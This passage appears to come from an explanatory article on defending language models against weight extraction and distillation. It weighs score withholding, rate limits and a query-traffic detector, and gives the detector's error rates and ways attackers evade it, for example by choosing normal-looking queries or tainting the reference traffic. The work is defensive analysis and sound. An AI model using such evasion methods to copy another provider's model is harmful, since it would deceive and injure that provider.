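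That guarantee covers one sequence at a time. For a group of k sequences, the limit on the ratio becomes e^(kε), which soon becomes too large to be useful. A publisher testing whether a model was trained on its whole archive, or a reader looking for a fact repeated on thousands of pages, could therefore still succeed. Differential privacy also does not protect the weights, since the chip uses them in the same way however the developer trained them.

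### Fewer scores and fewer queries

Padding network packets leaves a chatbot's answers unchanged, but most defences of the output channel take something away from customers. The simplest is to withhold numerical scores, as OpenAI and Google partly did after researchers recovered the last layer of some models. Withholding them blocks or slows attacks that need precise numbers, but a competitor can still train a copy on the text alone.

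Without access to a model's scores, honest customers lose a way to check what they are paying for. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit of nine companies serving Meta's Llama models, in which 11 of 31 services gave answers measurably different from those of the official weights. The auditors used only text, but a customer may need many queries to catch a dishonest provider that way. Scores would give more information per query, although normal differences between machines make them harder to interpret.

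Rate limits work best against attacks that need huge numbers of queries. The attack on the small digit network took about 5.4 million queries for the first layer alone. One account sending 1,000 queries a day would need nearly 15 years to make that many. Distillation is easier to spread across accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, and a software developer using a coding assistant could easily need that many. A limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also stop many paying customers.

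### Looking for extraction in the traffic

A provider can look for groups of queries that differ from normal use instead of limiting everyone. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that converts each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares a batch of 1,500 queries with earlier traffic known to come from honest users. It raises an alarm if the batch differs from that traffic more than batches from honest users normally differ from each other. The detector needs no examples of attacks, much as correlation analysis needs no profile.

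It flagged 0.3% of honest batches. The table shows how often it detected an attack when only part of the batch was hostile.

| Hostile share of the batch | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The low false-alarm rate matters for large services. A service with 10 million queries a day would fill about 6,700 batches and get about 20 false alarms. The next-best detector in the comparison flagged 14.2% of honest batches, which would produce about 950 false alarms a day. Each alarm covers 1,500 queries without identifying the hostile ones, so a provider that blocked everyone in the batch could cut off many honest customers.

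The provider can check each account separately, which prevents honest traffic from diluting the attack. An account with 670 exchanges wouldn't fill a batch of 1,500, but in batches of 100 the detector still caught nearly all attacks if at least a quarter of the queries were hostile. It caught 1.2% of attacks when only 5% of the queries were hostile.

Real traffic would probably be harder to judge. Much of the legitimate traffic in the tests came from datasets for a single task, such as classifying film reviews, but a commercial chatbot receives far more varied questions. The distillation campaigns Anthropic reported also focused on subjects such as coding, which legitimate customers ask about too. The detector uses only the text of the queries, not the account data that Anthropic used.

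An attacker can also choose queries that look more normal. In one test, this reduced detection from 84% to 70% when 5% of the traffic was hostile, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. A more serious problem is that the reference traffic, which is meant to be honest, may already contain attacks. When 5% of the reference traffic was hostile, the detector flagged 63% of honest batches and almost never detected new batches with the same share of hostile queries. A provider that discovers a campaign months after it began may find that its records are contaminated in this way.
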